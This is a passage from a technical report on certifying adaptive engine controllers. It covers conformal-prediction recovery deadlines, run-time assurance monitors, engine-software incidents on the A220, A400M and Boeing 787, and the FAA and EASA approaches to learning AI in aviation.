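A simple monitor detects only that the error is growing. If it also latches, meaning that it does not return control automatically, the controller never gets to use what it has just learned. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, a companion paper (Shojaei, 2026), reports that a latching monitor can suppress even a capable controller in this way.

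### Deriving the deadline

The deadline comes from split conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one. It is called "split" because engineers build the model with one set of data and calibrate the bound with another. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) stress in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the method works with any model, however poor, and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution.

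Here the quantity to bound is the recovery time. Engineers finish the controller, run it through *n* fault episodes that it has not met in training, and sort the recovery times from shortest to longest. If they accept a probability α that the controller will miss the deadline, they choose the recovery time in position *k*:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 runs and an α of 5 per cent, *k* is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the deadline is the 95th shortest recovery time.

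This works because, if the next real fault comes from the same source as the 99 calibration runs, its recovery time is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, from shortest to longest. It meets the deadline if it ranks among the 95 shortest, which has a probability of 95/100. This probability is called the coverage. The argument requires only that the episodes be exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability. They do not have to be independent.

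If the 95th shortest time is 6.2 seconds, a controller that recovers after 5 seconds keeps control of the engine, while one that would need 8 seconds loses it at 6.2 seconds.

The calibration also needs a definition of recovery. In a simulation in *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026), a naive controller returned the system to its safe region after 0.707 seconds, but the system then left the region again. A calibration that treated the first return as recovery would have counted this as a quick success. An engine should count as recovered only once thrust and the protected quantities have remained acceptable for some time.

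The controller may never recover in some runs. Engineers can count the recovery times for those runs as infinite, but with 99 runs and 95 per cent coverage, five such failures make the 95th shortest time infinite, leaving no finite deadline. If they exclude those runs, the 95 per cent coverage applies only to faults from which the controller can recover.

### Autonomy from statistics, safety from the monitor

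A deadline alone would let a controller damage the system for 6.2 seconds. Shojaei therefore adds a second check that takes over immediately if the system is about to break a hard limit, regardless of how much time remains. The deadline limits how long the controller may perform poorly when its performance is not yet dangerous.

The statistically derived deadline determines how long the controller can stay in charge while it recovers, and the verified monitor enforces the hard safety limits. A deadline that is too short removes a controller that would have recovered, while one that is too long prolongs poor performance, though the hard limits still apply. The statistical guarantee would be a poor basis for safety because it can fail when a new fault is unlike the calibration faults. The monitor's limits don't depend on how often each fault occurs.

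In the spacecraft system, the monitor enforces nine rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold over time. It predicts whether the spacecraft will break one of them. Shojaei used the program Kind 2 to prove that the predictor is sound, though the proof applies only to the system as modelled.

Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) set out conditions for relying on a monitor of this kind. It must be independent of the system it monitors and have a higher assurance level than that system, and engineers must be able to assure it by conventional means. A useful response must also be available when it detects a violation.

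That last condition is easier to meet on a spacecraft, which can often enter a safe hold and wait for instructions. An aircraft engine would have to switch to a reversionary controller, as in the Simplex arrangement that NASA adapted, and that controller has to work with the same broken part.

### Results on a simulated spacecraft

Shojaei tested an adaptive controller on a simulated spacecraft rather than an engine. A neural network estimated hidden actuator faults from the spacecraft's behaviour and adjusted the controller accordingly. The faults made actuators push the wrong way (sign faults) or push too weakly or too strongly (gain faults).

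| Controller and test | Faults recovered |
|---|---|
| Adaptive controller, sign faults within the training range | 97.8% |
| Adaptive controller, gain faults within the training range | 94.4% |
| Best conventional adaptive controller, gain faults | 55% |
| Fixed conventional controller with no allowance for faults | 0% |
| Network trained from scratch by reinforcement learning | 0% |
| Retrained adaptive controller, faults beyond the training range | 57–67% |

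With the recovery deadline, the controller remained 94.5 per cent autonomous, and the monitor still caught cases in which it did not recover.

The recovery rate for gain faults is too low for a 95 per cent deadline that counts every failure. If each run has a 5.6 per cent chance of failure, a set of 99 runs would contain five or more failures about two-thirds of the time, making the deadline infinite. Engineers would have to accept lower coverage, improve the controller, or limit the guarantee to recoverable faults.

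The fixed controller's zero result matters for engines because a reversionary controller is usually a fixed one. Many engine faults would be less severe than the one in this comparison. If a valve delivered only 80 per cent of the commanded fuel, a conventional engine controller would gradually increase its fuel command, because it accumulates past error. It could not correct a reversed actuator, because every correction would push the engine further from its target. For such a fault, switching to the trusted controller at the deadline would replace a controller that might still recover with one that cannot.

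### How reliable one deadline is

The 95 per cent figure is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that engineers might have used. An engine maker would calibrate the deadline once and install it on every aircraft in the fleet. If recoveries in those 99 runs happened to be unusually quick, the deadline would be too short on all of them.

Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the true coverage. For 99 runs and a 95 per cent target, it is a Beta distribution with parameters 95 and 5, so about nine calibrations in ten would produce a deadline with true coverage between 91 and 98 per cent. More runs narrow the range. For a 90 per cent target, Angelopoulos and Bates find that 1,000 runs typically give coverage between 88 and 92 per cent.

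Engineers can also choose a longer deadline from the same runs. If they use the 98th shortest time instead of the 95th, they can be about 96 per cent confident that the true coverage is at least 95 per cent. However, a controller that is not going to recover then stays in charge for longer.

An average can also hide a dangerous type of fault. Suppose 95 per cent of faults are drifting sensors, from which the controller always recovers in time, and 5 per cent are jammed vanes, from which it never does. The deadline has 95 per cent coverage although it fails for every jammed vane. Angelopoulos and Bates describe how to address this by calibrating each group separately. But to use the right deadline, the monitor must identify the fault's group, which the controller is still trying to do. The monitor could use the longest deadline of any group, but it would then wait too long for faults in the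 others.

### Faults unlike the calibration faults

Exchangeability is hard to justify for an engine because calibration faults would come mostly from simulations or a test bench, where engineers decide what breaks and how badly. In service, faults come from bird strikes, worn parts, maintenance errors and combinations that nobody tested.

Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, developed warning criteria for pilots who test aircraft with uncertain parameters, and calibrated them on simulated trajectories. Engineers can simulate a test pilot's manoeuvre because it is planned, but they have no such plan for the next engine fault.

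Shojaei's results beyond the training range suggest that unfamiliar faults could miss the recovery deadline far more often than the 5 per cent expected from calibration. If only 57 to 67 per cent of these faults end in recovery, at least 33 to 43 per cent will miss any deadline. Quadrupling the training set with faults from the familiar range made performance worse. Adding a wider variety of faults helped more than adding similar ones, and the same is probably true of calibration.

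*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a version of conformal prediction for changing conditions, which widens the bound to allow for a difference between calibration and deployment. Engineers first have to assume a maximum for that difference. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, considers it almost impossible to state useful assumptions about damage to an aircraft. For example, part of a control surface may have come off cleanly or may still be attached and flapping. A broken fan blade poses a similar problem.

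Another approach is to recalibrate during operation. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a method that updates the allowance for prediction errors at each control step. This could suit a forecast of exhaust temperature, which the system can compare with a sensor reading many times a minute. It may be less suitable for forecasting recovery from a fault, because each fault gives only one new data point and an engine may run for thousands of hours between faults.

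The controller must also stay the same after calibration. If engineers retrain it, the old recovery times describe a different controller, so the engineers need new runs. A controller that permanently changes its rules after each fault has the same problem in flight, because its second recovery starts from rules that the calibration did not cover.

A bound on recovery time derived from a model does not require examples of similar past faults. In the simulation that included the naive controller, an adaptive controller recovered in 0.528 seconds, and the mathematical bound was 2.324 seconds. The bound was more than four times the actual recovery time, but it was valid for any fault that fitted the equations. Damage that changes the equations would invalidate it.

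### When the engine cannot wait

The calibration measures how long the controller needs to recover, but not how long the aircraft can wait, which depends on the engine and the flight. A deadline of 6.2 seconds might be harmless at cruising altitude but too long just after take-off.

Surge leaves the least time to respond. Suppose the minimum surge margin is 11 per cent, and a fault makes the margin fall from 15 per cent at 10 percentage points per second. The margin reaches the minimum after 0.4 seconds. If the backup needs 0.15 seconds to reduce the fuel flow, the monitor has to switch to it within 0.25 seconds, or 16 control cycles. If the controller needs several seconds to identify the fault, the backup would take over long before the controller's deadline, just as it would with a simple monitor.

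*Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) reduces this problem to two properties that software can try to prove. The monitor must sample often enough to detect rising risk in time, and the system must then return to a lower risk within a bounded period. For surge, both proofs would depend on an estimate of the margin.

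*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) proposes a more flexible hard limit for robots. This limit leaves the main controller unrestricted as long as a certified recovery mode could still take over safely. Engineers need an accurate model only of the recovery mode, but on a damaged engine that model would have to include the damage.

Engines have an advantage over the spacecraft here, because their protection logic can limit the fuel without removing the controller. The adaptive controller could keep learning while the acceleration limiter restricts the fuel flow. This works less well if the fault is in the fuel valve, which the controller and the limiter both use. If the valve delivers 20 per cent too much, a limit of 1.2 kilograms per second initially lets through 1.44.

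Switching first and learning afterwards would be safer. *Adaptive Nonlinear Control with Online Identification and Receding-Horizon Optimization* keeps the system under a safe policy, such as a backup controller, while it identifies the new behaviour, and adds a limited disturbance only if the application permits. An engine could do this when the backup can cope with the fault. Identifying the fault would probably take longer, because a cautious controller varies the fuel less.

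Recovery deadlines are therefore best suited to faults that reduce performance slowly and leave plenty of surge margin. One of NASA's simulated faults, in which the controller gradually reduced the fuel after take-off power, was of this kind, but the aircraft might have needed the lost thrust.

### Errors per fault and per flight hour

A finite deadline needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration runs. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the only valid deadline is infinite. For an α of 5 per cent, the minimum is 19 runs. For an α of one in 100,000, it is 99,999 runs, and the deadline is then the longest recovery time in those runs.

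That number is manageable in simulation. If each run covers 10 seconds and the model runs 100 times faster than the engine, all 99,999 runs take less than three hours. Breaking a real engine that many times is not feasible, so the evidence for the small error rate would have to come from the simulator.

It is tempting to choose one in 100,000 because the FAA's guideline for loss of thrust control is one event per 100,000 engine flight hours. But α is a probability per fault episode. The hourly rate of missed deadlines also depends on how often faults occur:

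missed deadlines per hour = faults per hour × α

If every missed deadline caused a loss of thrust control, and nothing else did, the guideline would permit these values:

| One fault every | Largest permitted α | Minimum calibration runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 |
| 1,000 hours | 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 10,000 hours | 1 in 10 | 9 |

In practice, other causes would account for part of the permitted rate, so α would have to be smaller. α could be larger if a reversionary controller could handle the fault, because the engine would then lose only the adaptive controller's extra performance when a deadline was missed.

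A controller can meet the deadline and still lose control of thrust before then. If it swings the thrust by 15 per cent for five seconds while it identifies a fault, it would exceed the 10 per cent that the FAA normally accepts. The calibration would count this as a success, although it might already be the loss of thrust control that the guideline is meant to limit.

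## Accidents and incidents involving engine control software

Most of the evidence on adaptive engine controllers comes from simulations, in which the designers decide what can go wrong, but conventional engine software has a long record in service. Some of its failures involved actions that dynamic risk management would take automatically, such as changing a control schedule or restricting an engine that seems faulty. The engine software on the Airbus A220, the Airbus A400M and the Boeing 787 followed fixed rules, which engineers changed only on the ground.

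### The A220's new vane schedule

On 25 July 2019, the left engine of a Swiss International Air Lines A220 failed as the aircraft climbed through 32,000 feet over France. When the crew tried to shut the engine down, its control computer had already done so. They diverted to Paris and landed using the other engine. The first rotor of the low-pressure compressor, a ring of blades made in one piece with its hub, had broken loose, gone through the compressor casing and left through the back of the engine. French investigators searched the countryside for the rotor but found only small fragments of the engine. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) led the investigation, and accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summary ENG19IA029* reproduces the NTSB's findings.

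Three more engines of this type, the Pratt & Whitney PW1500G, failed in the same way by February 2020. All four were on aircraft of Swiss or Air Baltic, according to FlightGlobal. After the second failure, investigators recovered most of the rotor and examined the break, according to accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summary ENG19IA034*. A crack had started 0.084 millimetres below the surface at the root of a blade, although the metal there had no defect. It was a fatigue crack, which grows when a part bends back and forth many times. A blade that vibrates 1,000 times a second, for example, bends 40,000 times in 40 seconds.

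The NTSB traced the vibration partly to a software update. To increase the surge margin, the new version turned the compressor's inlet guide vanes further towards closed at high power, for example near the top of a climb. This made the following sequence more likely:

1. The blade tips of the compressor's third rotor sent turbulent air across the opening of a bleed-valve duct just behind it.
2. The air in the duct produced a tone, much as a bottle does when someone blows across its neck.
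3. The tone made the blades of the third rotor bend at one of their natural frequencies.
4. The vibration passed through the compressor to the first rotor, whose blades had a natural frequency close to the same value.
5. Those blades bent further than the metal could tolerate, and a crack formed and grew until the rotor broke.

The NTSB called the update a primary contributor, but the duct and the age of the engines also mattered. A new engine has very small gaps between its blade tips and the casing, which strengthen the vibration. As the engine runs in, the gaps widen and the vibration weakens. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney Turbofan Engines* (2020), the engines that failed had reached the airlines as spares, and each failed within 300 flights of installation.

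This makes it harder to choose a worst case for testing. Csank and colleagues tuned the acceleration limit of NASA's simulated engine in its fully worn state, because wear reduces the surge margin. For the A220's vibration, however, the newest engines were the worst case, so a vane schedule that is safe on a worn engine can still break a new one.

### Limits on fan speed

Transport Canada, the Canadian aviation authority, restricted how the engines could be used before anyone had established the cause. The early evidence pointed only to high thrust during climbs at high altitude. Transport Canada's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive CF-2019-37* (2019) gave operators seven days to introduce a maximum fan speed of 94 per cent above 29,000 feet. Before climbing past that height, pilots had to switch off the autothrottle, which sets thrust automatically, and then keep the fan speed within the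 limit themselves. Operators had to report any breach lasting more than 20 seconds.

In March 2020, the FAA ordered airlines to replace the software with a version that restored the original vane schedule. Engines with fewer than 300 flights since new or since their last workshop visit had to get it within 15 flights, and all others within 90 days. A later version automatically limited fan speed to 95.2 per cent above 29,000 feet, so pilots no longer had to do this by hand.

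Pratt & Whitney then removed the source of the tone by shortening the duct. In July 2022, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney Turbofan Engines* (2022) required the new duct at each engine's next workshop visit. Until then, if an engine exceeded 95.2 per cent above 29,100 feet for 40 seconds or more, and the computer reported it, mechanics had to inspect the first rotor within 15 flights. The FAA estimated that the new duct would cost about $161,000 per engine, including 428 hours of work. Replacing the software took two hours and cost $170. Engineers can therefore quickly correct a bad schedule throughout a fleet, or just as easily introduce one.

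A system that estimated risk in flight would probably not have prevented the first failure. The control computer measured fan speed and controlled the vane angle, but it did not measure how far the compressor blades were bending. Investigators needed acoustic tests and flights with special instruments to identify the vibration. The new schedule could have looked safer than the old one on surge margin, temperature and shaft speed, the quantities in the York framework's list of objectives, and a search that rewarded surge margin might have selected it.

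The bounds of SCANN, York's neural vane controller, might not have excluded the schedule either. Kurd and Kelly derived the bounds from an analysis of stalls, surges, overheating and overspeed, which did not include resonance in a duct. The York safety argument depends on a complete list of hazards compiled before the flight. If this vibration was missing from the list, the system would not have been designed to detect it.

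An estimate of risk could have been more useful once engineers knew the cause. A computer could have estimated the accumulated fatigue damage from the engine's age, fan speed, altitude and time spent above the limit, all of which were available without a new sensor. It could then have allowed a well-used engine to run faster than a new one, whereas Transport Canada's limit was the same for both. To set different limits, engineers would have needed test data on how quickly blades crack at each speed and gap size.

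### The A400M's missing torque data

On 9 May 2015, an Airbus A400M, a military transport with four turboprop engines, crashed about 1.6 kilometres from Seville's airport during a test flight before delivery to Turkey. Four of the six people on board died. Spanish military investigators examined the accident, but the public account depends mainly on statements by Airbus and press reports about the investigation.

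According to the preliminary analysis reported by Airforce Technology, the power of engines 1, 2 and 3 froze after take-off and did not respond to the crew. According to a description quoted in Australian Aviation's *Investigators say engines stuck in ‘flight idle’ on crashed A400M*, the pilots then pulled the levers back to flight idle, the lowest setting for use in the air, to reduce power. The power of the three engines fell to idle and stayed there for the rest of the flight, although the pilots tried to increase it again. Engineering News' *A400M crash* reports that Airbus found no abnormality in any other system.

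The engines failed to respond because their control computers lacked data on torque, the twisting force on a shaft. A turboprop gets most of its thrust from a propeller, and the power that reaches the propeller is:

power = torque × rotational speed

The computer uses calibration values to convert a sensor's signal into torque. In a hypothetical example, a signal of 6 units and a calibration of 10 kilonewton-metres per unit give a torque of 60 kilonewton-metres. Without the calibration, the computer cannot determine whether the engine is running at half power or overloading its gearbox.

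Someone had accidentally erased the file with these values from three of the four control computers while installing software. AirLive's *Airbus transport #A400M crash caused by “wipe” of critical engine control data* (2015) takes this from a Reuters report that cites people familiar with the investigation. AirLive also reports that the three engines shut down, and Fortune (2015) reports that they stalled. Airbus's account that they kept running at idle is more reliable because it is consistent with the investigators' analysis of the flight recorders.

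Fortune also reports, citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, that the control software had no known bugs and that the fault lay in its installation. That does not clear the design, because a program can work as written and still be unsafe if it lets an aircraft take off without essential data. Hepher (2017) reports in *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* that the pilots had no warning of a problem until the engines failed. Spanish investigators also found that Airbus and European safety authorities had learned of a similar weakness in late 2014, seven months before the crash.

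Keeping an engine at low power may be a sensible precaution when its torque is unknown, because extra fuel could damage the gearbox or propeller. If one engine is held at low power at cruising altitude, the other three can usually keep the aircraft flying. At Seville, three engines were held at low power within minutes of take-off, when the aircraft needed power to climb and had little height to recover.

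Having four engines gave little protection because the same installation mistake affected three of them, just as one programming error can affect every engine that runs the same software.

The computers received a torque signal, but no check stopped the aircraft from taking off without the values needed to interpret it. Such a check would not have required an estimate of risk, because a computer can establish before the engines start whether the file holding those values is present and valid. Ten days after the crash, Airbus told all A400M operators to make specific checks on their engine control units.

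In the air, a risk estimate could have helped only if the aircraft had another way to control the engines. With the total-risk formula of McGlynn and colleagues, a system could have compared the danger of overloading the engines with that of flying without their power. Suppose the aircraft had a 90 per cent chance of crashing with three engines at idle. If restoring their power reduced this to 20 per cent but carried a 10 per cent risk of losing the necessary thrust through damage, the total risk would be:

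1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.20) = 28%

These figures are invented, but they show why protecting the engines could be the wrong priority just after take-off. The computers would have had to set the power without a usable torque value to act on the result, perhaps using fuel flow and shaft speed instead. A reversionary controller, like the one in NASA's run-time assurance tests, would have helped only if it did not depend on the erased file.

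A timely warning might also have helped. The three engines were producing more than idle power until the pilots pulled the levers back. If the pilots had known that they could not restore that power, they might have left the levers where they were, though they would still have had to control and land an aircraft with three engines stuck at a high setting.

### The Boeing 787 at Osaka

On 17 January 2019, both engines on an All Nippon Airways (ANA) Boeing 787 carrying 118 people stopped after it landed at Osaka. AVweb's *Engines Quit On Landing 787* reports that they stopped just after the crew selected reverse thrust, which redirects air forwards to slow the aircraft. The 787 rolled to a stop about 8,000 feet along the runway. The crew and technical staff tried for 40 minutes to restart the engines before a vehicle towed the aircraft to the gate.

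ANA found no engine failure (ATW, *ANA finds no engine failure in 787-8 dual shutdown*). The airline said that a safeguard had activated properly on both engines. This was probably thrust-control malfunction protection, which shuts down an engine on the ground if it produces high thrust that the pilots have not commanded. Such thrust could push the aircraft off the side or end of the runway.

The exact trigger is less certain. According to a website's report cited by AVweb, Boeing warned in a bulletin that mishandling the reverse-thrust controls could activate the protection. This is consistent with when the engines stopped, but it does not show how the crew moved the levers or what thrust the computers detected. Aviation Safety Network's *Incident Boeing 787-8 Dreamliner JA825A, Thursday 17 January 2019* is, by its own notice, based only on news, social media or unofficial sources. The Osaka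 event is therefore good evidence that two engines without a mechanical fault can stop together, but weak evidence about any flaw in the protection.

### A false detection that lasted until landing

A similar shutdown two years later has an official explanation. On 11 July 2021, an Air Baltic A220 with PW1500G engines flew from Riga to Copenhagen. At the start of the descent, a caution light for the right throttle came on. The crew completed the checklist and continued the approach. Both engines shut down when both main wheels were on the ground. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation A21F0092* (2021), the aircraft cleared the runway and stopped on a taxiway, and nobody was hurt.

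The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney Turbofan Engines* (December 2022) explains a shutdown of this kind. The autothrottle had increased thrust to hold the aircraft's Mach number, and the pilots pulled the levers to idle immediately afterwards. Because an engine cannot slow down instantly, it briefly produced more thrust than commanded.

| Stage of flight | Commanded thrust | Actual thrust | State of the protection |
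|---|---|---|---|
| Autothrottle maintains speed | Rising | Rising | No fault detected |
| Pilots pull the levers to idle | Idle | Still high for a moment | Detects a malfunction and stores it |
| Descent and approach | Set by the levers | Follows the command | Fault still stored, engines keep running |
| Wheels touch the runway | Set by the levers | Falls to zero | Shuts down both engines |

The computers kept the fault stored after the disagreement ended, but did not act on it in the air because the protection works only on the ground. Mentour Pilot's *Air Baltic A220 Engine Shut Down* quotes a text in which Air Baltic later explained this restriction to its crews. The restriction prevents a false detection from stopping an engine in flight, but in this case it also delayed the shutdown until the crew needed to brake.

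The FAA found that the loss of engine power and hydraulic systems had impaired the brakes, so a function meant to keep the aircraft on the runway made it harder to stop. The Federal Register's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Canada Limited Partnership* (2022) lists loss of braking, loss of control and a runway excursion as possible results of a double shutdown. In the first A220 compressor failure, by contrast, the computer shut down an engine that had already broken, and the other engine was healthy.

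The pilots at Copenhagen also could hardly have predicted the shutdown. The caution light concerned only the right throttle, but both engines stopped. AeroInside's *Baltic BCS3 at Copenhagen on Jul 11th 2021* (2021) quotes the Danish accident investigators as saying that neither the pilots nor the airline knew of the safety feature. The fault could even be present with no message appearing before landing. As an interim measure, Transport Canada and later the FAA required a new check during descent below 16,000 feet and revised procedures for the throttle cautions.

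A risk estimate could have helped here because the necessary information was available. The protection monitored the difference between commanded and actual thrust, and whether the aircraft was on the ground. After storing the fault, it did not take into account whether the difference had disappeared. The engines then followed their commands throughout the descent and approach, which was evidence that they were not malfunctioning. A system that kept updating its estimate would have assigned a lower probability to an engine malfunction before landing.

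The detection of a malfunction on both engines suggested a false alarm. Suppose a real malfunction of this kind occurs on one engine once in 10 million flights, and an abrupt throttle movement causes a false detection on both engines once in a million flights. Two independent malfunctions would coincide once in 100 trillion flights, so a double detection would be 100 million times more likely to be false than to come from two such malfunctions. The comparison would change if a programming error could cause real high thrust in both engines, since they run the same software. Sharing information between the engines' computers could also give a single fault a new way to affect both.

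Pratt & Whitney chose a simpler correction. The new software has different criteria for detecting a malfunction and can clear a stored fault during the flight. The FAA gave operators 12 months from 31 January 2023 to install it. The correction uses later evidence about the engine, as a risk estimate would, but engineers can specify and test its conditions in advance.

The same approach would be harder to apply to an event like the one at Osaka. If the reverse-thrust controls did trigger the protection there, the computers had only the landing roll to distinguish an unusual lever movement from a dangerous engine. An aircraft rolling at 130 knots covers about 200 metres in three seconds. Waiting that long for better evidence would reduce false shutdowns, but a malfunctioning engine would meanwhile keep pushing the aircraft forwards.

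## What the FAA and EASA accept from systems that learn

Neither the FAA nor the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has an established way to approve an aircraft engine controller that changes its own rules in flight. Regulators could examine Pratt & Whitney's corrected engine software for the A220 before airlines installed it, but they cannot examine a controller's in-flight changes before they take effect. Both agencies will consider neural networks that stop learning before they enter service, but so far only for functions less critical than engine control.

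### The engine-control rules

14 CFR 33.28 in the United States and CS-E 50 in Europe apply to an engine's control system whether or not it learns, and neither mentions learning. Both require the manufacturer to develop the software by an approved method that suits how critical the software is. For a turbine engine, this normally means DO-178C at Level A, the highest design assurance level.

The rules also require the manufacturer to show that if a fault makes the system change to another control mode, the engine does not surge, exceed its limits or produce unacceptable swings in thrust. In a run-time assurance system, this would include the switch from the advanced controller to the reversionary one. Continued learning makes this harder to show, because the controller may bring the engine into states from which nobody has tested the switch.

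Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) why DO-178C is poorly suited to neural networks. Engineers normally trace each line of code to a requirement and check that their tests have exercised all the code. In a conventional limiter, one test might run the line that reduces fuel above 105 per cent speed, and another the line that leaves fuel unchanged. In a neural network, every neuron takes part in every calculation, so a single test can exercise the whole network but reveal almost nothing about how it responds to other inputs. Engineers also cannot trace the 105 per cent limit to a particular weight.

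### Learned and learning AI

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) separates learned AI, which stays the same in operation, from learning AI, which continues to change.

For learned AI, the manufacturer shows that a particular version is safe before anyone uses it. The aircraft's normal safety programme then monitors it in service. The manufacturer may retrain the network on flight data and release an update, but has to repeat the safety work for each version. The FAA expects its existing rules for aircraft systems to be adequate here, although engineers still need new methods to show that a network complies with them.

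This approach fails if the network learns in flight. Suppose 200 twin-engined aircraft each make five flights a day, and every engine's controller updates itself once per flight. The fleet would produce 2,000 new versions a day. The FAA concludes that nobody can qualify each one, so the manufacturer would have to show that the learning process itself is safe.

According to the roadmap, the safeguards can be in the operating environment, possibly as a run-time monitor, or in the learning process. SCANN, York's neural vane controller, takes the second approach by checking every update against its bounds before adopting it. But the FAA endorses no particular design. It warns that a system may learn from wrong or unrepresentative data and gradually become less safe than the version the FAA approved. It adds that new regulations may be necessary, perhaps with active monitoring or repeated certification.

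The FAA calls learning AI, which continues to learn in operation, a research topic and gives it a lower priority. In 2024 it expected work on assuring such systems to stay at the earliest stage, "discovery", for more than three years. It thought regulators might agree on methods for highly critical learned AI, which stays fixed after training, between 2027 and 2029.

The roadmap is Version I, and no later version appears to have come out by late 2026. The FAA had planned to publish its first position papers on particular uses of AI in early 2026. At the end of September, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts.

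### From an altitude adviser to a Level A argument

Meanwhile, the FAA is learning from individual projects. When a company proposes a use of AI, it and the FAA record in an "issue paper" what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace did this for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins submitted the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed to a method of showing compliance. The function is Level D, three levels below a typical engine controller, and the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation, whereas an engine responds directly to the fuel flow it receives.

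Researchers at GE have since worked out what an argument for a Level A network might look like. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, use a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. Neural networks estimate its heading and distance from the centreline using three cameras, and the autopilot steers. The argument depends on three "overarching properties":

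- intent, meaning that the requirements describe what the system really needs to do;
- correctness, meaning that the system meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions;
- innocuity, meaning that nothing else in the system has an unacceptable effect on safety.

Tests showing that a neural engine controller makes thrust follow the throttle would be evidence of correctness. Evidence of innocuity would have to show that the network does not, for example, cut the fuel at an untested combination of altitude and speed. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Paul and colleagues wrote their report for the FAA, but it is not FAA policy. It covers only networks trained by supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer.

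The FAA is also interested in run-time assurance. In its roadmap, it asks whether engineers designed the monitor's model correctly, why the backup is not the primary system if it can guarantee safety, and how confident anyone can be in that guarantee. For an engine, the backup is not the primary system because an advanced controller performs better, which is why NASA wanted one. Confidence in the backup is harder to justify after damage, because engineers designed it for an undamaged engine.

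*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an FAA study published in June 2026, leaves these questions open. It assesses run-time assurance and planned responses to failures as ways to reduce risk. It recommends new standards and certification processes for AI, and more research on real-time monitoring. The project ended in September 2024, so the study's publication does not mean the FAA has a new position.

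### EASA's 2025 proposal

EASA started with general rules instead of individual projects. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The notice responds to the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and is still a proposal.

EASA classifies AI by how much authority people give it. At Level 1, the AI helps a person make decisions, for example by recommending a thrust setting. At Level 2, it can make decisions or act under a person's oversight. Level 3 is advanced automation, with little or no human involvement during the operation. These levels are separate from the design assurance levels A to D. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2.

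An engine controller is hard to classify under this scheme. The pilot sets the throttle and can shut the engine down, which suggests Level 2, but cannot override a FADEC's individual fuel commands. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, quotes Andrew Mitchell, a flight school's head of training, who describes Level 3B as decisions that people cannot override. By that description, a neural FADEC could be Level 3B and therefore outside the proposal.

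The limit on criticality is a clearer obstacle. EASA told Halldale that it would initially limit how critical an AI system may be. Before the proposal appeared, Bezzecchi and colleagues quoted EASA as accepting only machine-learning components that contain no Level A or B items. A manufacturer also could not claim a lower level merely because the network was a small part of a larger system. Protection logic at Level A would not stop a network from giving too little thrust, so even with run-time assurance the network itself might need a high level.

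EASA also excludes learning in service, and told Halldale that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Developers have to train the system offline and introduce each update through a controlled, documented process. The FAA treats learned AI similarly, but it left learning AI for later research, while EASA wants to prohibit it for now.

A frozen network may still fall outside the proposal. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the framework includes supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without being given the right answers. The framework is based on EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, a rulemaking plan that uses the agency's earlier guidance for Levels 1 and 2. That guidance did not fully address reinforcement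 learning, the method used to train the J85 and variable-cycle engine controllers.

### Concept Paper Issue 03

In June 2026, EASA proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3. EASA (2026) says these additions complete the technical scope of its AI roadmap. Symbolic AI draws conclusions from an explicit store of facts and rules, much as York's policy generator would use its store of cause-and-effect relations.

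A concept paper shows manufacturers what EASA is likely to ask for, but it is not law. Nobody can test every behaviour of a learning system, so EASA would have developers define the conditions in which the system may operate and show that it works within them, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the paper's opening chapters. For an engine, these conditions might include ranges of altitude, Mach number and wear. For Level 3 systems without a person in charge, an independent oversight system could take over watching the AI and intervening, an arrangement that resembles run-time assurance.

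Neither document was final in late 2026. Comments on the November 2025 proposal closed in March, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA had also not yet published a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Comments on Issue 03 closed on 12 August, and EASA's download page lists it as a proposed issue.

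### The industry standard

The FAA and EASA both accept DO-178C for conventional software. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a counterpart for machine learning, which will be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

The committee's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first issue of the standard to models that are trained by supervised learning and do not adapt in service, and to functions that the hazard assessment rates no higher than Level C. The committee also treats a deployed model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, whereas a dynamic safety case would let confidence in the model rise and fall during a flight.

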